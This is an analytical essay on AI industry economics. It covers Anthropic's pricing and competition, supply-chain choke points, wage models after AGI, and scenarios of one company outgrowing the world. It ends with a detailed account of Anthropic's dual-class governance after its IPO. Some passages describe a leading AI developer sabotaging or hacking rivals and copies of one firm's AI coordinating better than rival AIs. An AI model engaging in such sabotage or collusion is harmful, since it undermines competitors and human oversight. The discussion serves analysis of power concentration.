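In May 2026, Opus cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, cost $0.95 and $4. At these list prices, a programming job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $52.50 with Opus and $9.90 with Kimi. (Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly make the real bills much smaller.) Opus would still be cheaper if it saved a $100-an-hour engineer half an hour of corrections. Nishball and colleagues argue along these lines that Kimi puts very little pressure on Opus's price.

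Some American companies do use Chinese models. Cursor, which sells a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5. This matters because programming is one of Anthropic's main businesses. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason to avoid a Chinese model. Application companies can also train an open-weight model further for their own product, which makes them less dependent on a supplier that may later compete with them.

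The market for open-weight models is spread across many developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It counted at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, included only models less than a year old, because old software keeps downloading outdated models automatically. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, first as hobbyists and online communities adapted image generators, and later as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen spread. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers had 15.8%. Most of the remaining downloads were of models from individuals and international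 groups.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The shares that Longpre and colleagues list for the ten leading developers in that last year imply an index of roughly 460 to 570, about as concentrated as a market of 20 equal firms. The true figure is probably higher, because the largest entry on the list is a community that repackages other people's models.

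Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. They also don't measure revenue. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that one firm could currently control the supply of open-weight models.

Open-weight models may not spread profit widely, because they still need chips. Cheap models may therefore increase Nvidia's sales while reducing model developers' margins. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, which would give Nvidia a further interest in open models.

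### Choke points in the supply chain

A choke point is a step in production that buyers can't avoid and very few suppliers can perform. In AI, the choke points are mostly far from the developers in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each layer of that chain. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

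| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, is above 1,800. ASML has no rival in leading-edge lithography, the printing of the finest circuits. One company does nearly 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Further up the supply chain, one country produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips.

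Akimitsu argues that the main danger at a choke point is losing the supply, because a higher price would usually do little harm. If gallium were 0.1% of a product's cost, a tenfold price increase would raise that cost by only 0.9%. If the gallium stopped arriving, the factory making the product might have to close. A supplier in this position could have great power over the industry without earning much of its profit.

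The argument works less well for memory, which is a large part of a server's cost. Scarcity moved a lot of money between layers without anyone cutting off supply. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in a year. According to Axios, shares in Micron, an American memory maker, rose almost 16% after it reported huge profits, while shares in server makers and cloud companies that buy memory fell sharply. Apple raised the prices of its laptops and tablets.

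Concentration is also a poor guide to profit margins. ASML has the highest possible concentration score, yet its operating margin is about half of Nvidia's. The low score for frontier models is based on usage, which is spread among about a dozen providers. Revenue may be more concentrated, since many people use free or very cheap models.

A company can also use a choke point to hold back its competitors. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, but they need the same scarce capacity at TSMC's factories. Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia would gladly pay TSMC more if higher prices shut out rivals with less money. Choke points can weaken over time. Akimitsu found that mineral reserves are much less concentrated than refining, so other countries could build their own refineries, though this takes years.

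### Cheap output and scarce goods

People can spend a shrinking share of their money on a product even as it becomes essential to the economy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or few people would choose the job, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This Baumol effect raises the share of income that goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly.

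Suppose a household spends $50 a week on AI services and $50 on care for an elderly parent. The price of AI services then falls by 90%, and the household uses three times as much of them. It now spends $15 on AI, and care takes 77% of the $65 total, up from half. AI's share would have risen only if the household had used more than ten times as much AI as before.

So far, demand for AI has grown fast enough for spending on AI computing to rise despite the steep fall in prices that Korinek and McKelvey estimated. But demand can eventually stop keeping pace with falling prices, as it did for food. About 40% of American workers were in farming around 1900, and fewer than 2% are today, although farms produce far more. If the same happened with AI, spending would shift to whatever remained scarce, perhaps land, energy or personal attention from other people.

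In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why this might not protect human workers if AI could do everything. He assumes that AGI exists, meaning a finite amount of compute can replace any kind of human work, and that total compute grows without limit. He separates work into two kinds. To keep growing, the economy needs ever more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but it needs only a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include crafts or hospitality.

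If people alone did some bottleneck task, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, just as Baumol described. But with AGI, the price can rise only until using compute becomes cheaper. Compute then takes over part of the task, and the bottleneck disappears. In the simplest version, where all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everything people do, and A is output per unit of compute. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). If H stays at 1 while Q grows from 1 to 9 and then to 99, labour's share falls from 50% to 10% and then to 1%. Wages do not fall as Q grows. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop rising with the economy.

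This outcome could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers perform about 10^21. If each of 8 billion people performs 10^17, total compute would have to grow about 800,000-fold to match humanity's. If it tripled every year, that would take about 12 years. The range of brain estimates alone could make the required growth ten times smaller or larger.

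Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes competitive markets. Under that assumption, the income in his model goes to compute, and the method for turning compute into work earns nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic would then profit only from the machines they owned, but they have rented most of the machines they use. The owners of compute might not earn unusually high returns either. If anyone could build a data centre, competition would push rents down towards the cost of building and replacing the machines, as Smith expects. To keep a large profit, the owners would need something competitors couldn't easily reproduce, such as scarce chips, power connections or permits.

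### After a crash

A crash could reduce the AI industry's profits but leave it more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns that after a bust like the one in the railways, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. After the financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of American track were bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many failed lines into a few large systems.

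*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares AI with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid too much optical fibre. In this account, investors would suffer huge losses, while utilities and infrastructure funds might buy cheap assets and use them for the next phase of growth. Ownership of these assets would then move outside the AI industry, and low computing prices could help new developers enter.

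The outcome would depend largely on which companies still had money. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter and could use such sums for acquisitions instead, but its sales would collapse if customers stopped building data centres. Alphabet could still draw on its advertising revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months. If its revenue fell sharply, Anthropic might have to sell itself to a larger company.

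AI chips also lose their value within a few years, whereas railway track and fibre can last for decades. A buyer who waited long for a bargain would get mostly outdated chips. The most valuable things to buy would probably be long-term electricity contracts, buildings with power connections, and the research teams of failing developers. Infrastructure funds could easily buy the contracts and buildings, but the research teams would be more useful to another AI developer.

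## Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

Even a company that kept most of the profit from AI would still produce far less than everyone else combined. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker said he probably wouldn't bet on it, according to 凤凰网. An Anthropic executive called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei did not address the remark directly. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist.

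The rumour is little evidence of whether such a thing could happen. The most useful source on that question is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). The essay is mostly about countries, but a short appendix applies the same reasoning to companies. Davidson calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

### Growth that feeds on size

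If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their shares never change, however high the rate is. Davidson's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises. After AGI, an economy could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. A larger economy would also do more research, so its machines would improve faster and it would grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

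Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is time, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0), which happens sooner for an economy that starts larger. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

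Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Time passed, as a share of the leader's limit date | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| One half | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine tenths | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 hundredths | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

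If the leader were growing 30% a year at the start, its limit date would be three years and four months away. Its share would rise by only seven percentage points in the first half of that time, so an observer might easily miss what was happening.

Davidson also explains the effect as a lead in time. If two economies both grow 3% a year and one is 50% larger, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

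Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. The equation also implies that a company with a thousandth of world output would grow at about a thousandth of the rate of everyone else and would soon be insignificant. Superexponential growth alone can't take an AI developer from its present size to half of the world economy, so it would first need some other advantage.

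### Trade, copying and later splits

The first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest is that countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other three-quarters would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest. It could then also demand better terms of trade, since the others would know that it could outgrow them without their help.

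He thinks the leading AI country might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio of the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries. A bloc of the United States and its main allies would have an easier start, since it already produces slightly more than half of world output.

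But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, American firms would have to rediscover how to build its machines before they could make more of the best chips. Davidson answers that a leader might accept a temporary loss. In his example, every country loses two-thirds of its output when trade stops suddenly, so the leader's share doesn't change. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its old output in about 19 months. The example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of output lost three-quarters of it while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 43%, and the others would outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a favourable deal.

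He finds technological diffusion a much stronger objection. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. In AI, DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training methods that American companies had developed. Trailing companies can also train their models on the answers of any AI system they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

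A leading country's own companies would also spread its technology. AI can design a better robot, but somebody still has to build it, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. An American developer could earn a great deal by having its AI direct workers in a German factory. The new robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American developers competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the gain. A government could ban such deals, but it would give up income to keep other countries behind. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies expanded their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

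One reader of the essay objected that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and a machine that took engineers a year to copy would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. He later granted that a follower six months behind might have AI too weak to copy the leader's technology, though it could still catch up if the leader needed many years to build its new physical economy. The two still disagreed about how quickly that would happen.

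The last objection is that a winning bloc could itself split in the same way. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. The problem is smaller within a single country, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

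A company can decide not to sell something that would help its rivals, while a government has to stop hundreds of competing firms from selling it. Davidson therefore expects technological diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country. A company's main disadvantage is that it starts much smaller.

### From a monopoly on AI to half of the world's machines

In Davidson's scenario, one developer first gets a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else and use its lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI compute. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals, for example by hacking them. Davidson expects AI eventually to do far more cognitive work than people, so this company would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

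A company with better AI than its rivals would still need factories, vehicles and power plants. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, four times yearly world output, and assumes that the company must acquire more of it than everyone else has. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company could not realistically buy that much. It would have to start with machines that could build more machines, and its physical capital would have to overtake the rest of the world's before a rival developed equally good AI.

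Davidson makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company acquires $1 trillion of such machines and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machines double every month, it has:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That is more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If the company doubles more slowly, it is still far below that total after the same nine months.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
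|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AGI. At that rate, the monopoly would have to last almost nine years, or longer if the rest of the world kept building too. The starting sum is also large, at slightly more than the world's expected AI investment in 2026.

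Davidson later added a note to the essay that makes the scenario more plausible. He had used the doubling time he expected when the company first developed AGI. He now thinks he should use the doubling time just after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. The company's AI would then be far more capable than early AGI, and the company would have had longer to experiment with robots.

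In discussion with readers, Davidson said the most plausible version might involve a lead of about six months, $250 billion of machines, and a doubling time that began at about a month and then got shorter. The doubling time would have to shorten because, if it stayed at a month, the company would have $16 trillion of capital after six months, only 4% of what everyone else had. Acceleration would also help the original scenario. One reader pointed out that the machines could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still double nine times in nine months if their growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the stock.

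Readers also disagreed about how much capital the company would need. One thought it could manage with less than half of the world's total, because its superior AI would get more out of each machine. But Davidson noted that the company could expand much faster with the help of firms such as ASML and TSMC, which might demand a large part of the gains, or wait six months and work with a rival. The reader who had expected slow copying thought the company could buy such firms, hire away their staff or go directly to their suppliers. Davidson replied that even then, replacing ASML would take many months.

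Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a strong monopoly and machines that could copy themselves very quickly, and governments would have to let it happen.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects economic doubling times much closer to a month than to a year. He explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to work in it, and the world's population grows by only about 1% a year. If AI and robots did all the work, the economy could double in the time its machines took to build another set of themselves.

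Shulman estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $30,000, could perform roughly as much computation as a human brain. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work. Rapid expansion would cost more, because chipmakers would have to build new factories. In 2022, TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue and $100 billion of buildings and equipment. If it had to recover that $100 billion in a single year, it might have to charge about 2.4 times as much. If the H100's price rose by the same factor, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month.

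For robots and energy, Shulman's estimates are longer but still under a year. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and might replace several workers if AI could control it well enough. Solar panels in sunny places can generate the energy used to make them in about eight months. The price of solar panels has fallen from around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and Shulman thinks another large improvement could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

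But a short payback time doesn't guarantee a short doubling time. Once chips did most skilled work, that work would no longer sell for $100 an hour. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that financial and physical returns would diverge, and tried to estimate the physical doubling time directly. A manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. To double everything within a year, it would have to recover most of that cost from the first year's output, so the capital cost of each robot might rise tenfold. Shulman expects larger scale, better designs and the end of most wages to make up for this. He concludes that the number of robots could double in well under a year at first, and later in a few months.

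Shulman also used living things to show what physics allows. Some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed takes a couple of days. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an industrial economy is extremely complicated. Shulman accepted that the trend is real but thought it came largely from scarce food and slow learning. Farmers have bred chickens that, given unlimited food, outgrow a wild adult in six weeks. A child needs years of education, whereas an AI company can copy a trained model onto every new chip. This answers the objection well for food and learning, but it doesn't show that robots, mines and chip factories could reproduce as easily as duckweed.

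Estimates of how quickly people could build the first robots vary widely. Shulman calculates that the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year, could use the same mass of material to make a billion human-sized robots. *Once robots can do physical jobs* estimates that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Denain and Rivière (2026) expect far fewer in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They think yearly production of humanoid robots, which was about 16,000 in 2025, could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027.

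In the most comparable earlier expansions, wars and similar shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. Robots also need precise gears in their joints, and the world's output of some types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Their numbers therefore apply more to the first few years than to Shulman's later period of rapid doubling. But those first years are also a problem for Davidson's company, because his nine months begin only when it already owns $1 trillion of self-copying machines. It would have to keep its monopoly while building them too. And if a new factory still took six months to build, the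 stock of machines could hardly double every month.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

At the start of 2026, the leading AI developers were almost level. The testing company Artificial Analysis compares models with its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. OpenAI's best model scored 50, Anthropic's 49 and Google's 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google then took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

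When the best models are this close, a single release can put another company in front. A company with a three-month lead would have to double its capital about every ten days to grow from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion before the lead ended, about three times as fast as the monthly doubling in Davidson's example.

These rankings are an imperfect measure of who is ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index may not apply to every use, and a public ranking leaves out models that companies haven't released. According to Kahn, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model posed critical cybersecurity risks. Baker was sure that Anthropic also had something better than its best public model. One developer could therefore be further ahead in private than the rankings suggest. Still, Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, replied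 to Baker that AI is the most competitive market in the world. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence fits his view, and these results show little sign of a monopoly.

A short lead could become more valuable if AI made research much faster. At 100 times the ordinary pace, three months would bring 25 years of progress. One of Davidson's readers thought a company three to six months ahead might keep others from catching up by sabotaging them, or by persuading the government to combine everyone's compute in a single national project that it would lead. Davidson thought this depended largely on how good AI became at persuasion and strategy. Buying up the compute would also be difficult, since rivals such as Google own much of it and have no need to sell.

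A company's speed matters partly because its opponents need time to unite. The forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* notes that even bitter enemies such as the United States and the Soviet Union joined forces against Nazi Germany. In this account, a company reaches "escape velocity" if it becomes too powerful to stop before such a coalition can act. The post treats the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months as an early sign. But by October, growth had slowed to a pace that would double the run rate in roughly nine months. At that pace, rivals and governments would have years to respond.

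A commenter on the same essay argued that a coalition of rivals might be less effective than its combined size suggests if copies of one company's AI cooperate better than AIs from different companies do. The essay's writer agreed with this point, which is close to Wei Dai's argument about AI-run firms. This difference in cooperation would matter most if AI systems were already making most of the decisions on both sides.

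### Making a lead permanent

A leader could still lose its position after outgrowing everyone else. Its growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest could have a far larger economy than anyone who stayed on Earth.

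Shulman describes how a country with a one-year head start might outgrow the rest of the world. If its number of robots doubled 12 times in that year, it would end with 4,096 times as many, perhaps enough to occupy the Moon and the asteroids. Other countries could later build equally good robots but find little left to claim. The Outer Space Treaty might prevent this, but only if governments used it to block industrial expansion.

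It is less clear that space could make a leader dominant in the first place. Other countries would see the danger and might insist on shares of space resources proportional to their economies. A leader with 60% of world output would then get 60% of the new resources, and its share of output would not rise. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take more than that. A company would face the same resistance, and it would need the fast self-copying machines before it could begin. Space therefore adds little to the chance that one company outgrows the world, though it could make that outcome very hard to reverse.

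## Who decides inside a dominant AI firm

An AI company could become very powerful long before it produced half of the world's output, and the people who control it might own almost none of it. Founders can sell most of the rights to the company's profits and still keep most of the votes.

### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

Suppose Halden has one billion shares, each with the same claim on its profit. The founders own 100 million special shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders have 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes, or 53%. They can elect every director on their own, although they are entitled to only 10% of the profit, or $2 billion of Halden's $20 billion.

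If special shares carry k votes each and ordinary shares carry one, the owners of the special shares have a majority of the votes once those shares make up more than 1/(k + 1) of the company. That threshold is 9.1% with ten votes per special share and 4.8% with twenty.

Founders can lose their voting majority when the company sells new shares. If Halden sold another 200 million ordinary shares, its founders would be left with 48% of the vote. AI developers need a lot of outside money, so their founders could lose their majority quickly.

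Share structures that give founders extra votes have become much more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have opposed the practice for years, but they also want to own the companies that use it. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes a company better, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

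### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each in its November flotation (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share, and the *S-1/A-3*, an amended version from shortly before the sale, has essentially the same terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
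| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

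Class F is a single share, and it keeps 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic sells, so the founders avoid the problem Halden's founders had. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) compared the plan to the one that protects the founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. The offer price and the company's valuation imply that Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares in total, so the founders together own about 9% of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with just under 2%. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did that, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

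No founder controls that vote alone. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the founders' company as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. A majority of them, currently four people, decides how to vote the share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is not a member, though Anthropic told a reporter that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

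Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four, although one of those appointments needs additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public purpose, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

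When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the trust had four members and one vacancy. Three trustees are a majority of either four or five, so three people could in principle choose most of Anthropic's board. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four built their reputation in that field.

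The trustees' power is also indirect. Popular AI points out that they have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company to wait, and they could replace directors who ignored them. The new directors could then order the chief executive to wait or appoint a new one. This might take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong.

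An earlier version of Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from before the company went public. The trustees could then try to stop the action through the directors they had chosen.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the agreement containing the details. The LessWrong post found no such override in the charter that applied before the flotation. Under that charter, shareholders could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. The post concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the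 unpublished agreement. It also found references to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This would explain why the employees have their own class of shares, Class E. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic planned to give its staff tie-breaking votes on some issues.

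On this reading, the staff would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees, and either side could lose. Employees know far more about the company than most shareholders do, and many joined because they cared about safety. But the founders manage the company, and employees who own ordinary shares would lose money if the trust insisted on a costly delay, so they might not be neutral judges.

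Secrecy makes the trust's independence hard to assess. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, called the trust opaque and reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules that govern it. If those rules let shareholders remove the trust easily, its four board seats would matter much less.

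### What public investors and suppliers can vote on

Class A shareholders can vote for three directors and on other general matters, including shareholder proposals. But Anthropic warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes become decisive only if the founders disagree or a decision needs more than a simple majority.

Amazon and Google have even less say, although they are two of the largest outside owners. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, together worth about $420 billion at the offer price. All of their shares are Class N, so they have a claim on more than a quarter of the profit but no general vote. Delaware law does give a class of shareholders a separate vote on some charter changes that would specifically harm that class. Class N shares also generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so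 the new owner could vote, but those votes would still be part of the 49.9%.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the flotation. Anthropic depends on most of them for chips or computing capacity, but it gave them no seats on its board.

### What happens as the founders leave

The founders keep their vote until their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the vote. With five left, three can decide how to use the 50.1%, and with three left, two can. If the last three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, one family could control the general vote.

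Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect three directors without the founders' majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders won't be able to replace all three directors at once. Companies used to adopt such terms to slow hostile takeovers. In an ordinary company with staggered terms, a buyer would need two yearly elections to win most of the seats, but at Anthropic a buyer could own every Class A share and still have only three of the seven directors.

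The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Its trustees would then be the most powerful people in the company. Trustees choose their own successors, so no outside group would elect the people who appoint most of the board. If the trust's share passed to someone with other aims, Anthropic's rules would still require directors to follow its public purpose. That requirement would offer much weaker protection than an independent trustee, because the new owner could choose the directors who interpret it.

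### Control of other AI companies

OpenAI also lets people with no claim on most of the profit appoint its directors. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the operating company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft had about 27% but not that right. The foundation's board had fewer than ten members, who choose their own successors, and nearly all of them also sat on the operating company's board. The foundation is a weak check on the company because its directors are mostly supervising themselves.

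Other AI companies are controlled by one or two founders. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 while owning roughly 13% of its shares, through a class of stock with ten votes per share, like Halden's. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and had about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes before it absorbed the AI developer xAI.

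Nvidia has only one class of share. Its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4% of the company, so large investment funds and millions of smaller shareholders could outvote him. TSMC's largest shareholder, a Taiwanese government fund, owns about 6%.

| Company | Who can replace most of the board | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 |
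| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2 |
| Anthropic | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 3 |
| OpenAI | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | About 5 |
| Nvidia, TSMC | Shareholders with most of the votes | Dozens of large investors, or many thousands of small ones |

The difference is smaller in everyday decisions than the table suggests. Huang has run Nvidia for more than thirty years, and while shareholders are content, he probably has as much freedom as Zuckerberg. In a crisis, however, Nvidia's board of about a dozen people could dismiss Huang, and its shareholders could dismiss the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace any directors who tried to dismiss him.

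Anthropic's three trustees also have less power than they appear to have in the table, because they cannot give the company orders and the founders may be able to overrule them. A company in which several groups can block each other is better protected against one person's bad judgement, but it may act more slowly in an emergency.

### Directors' duties, investors and lenders

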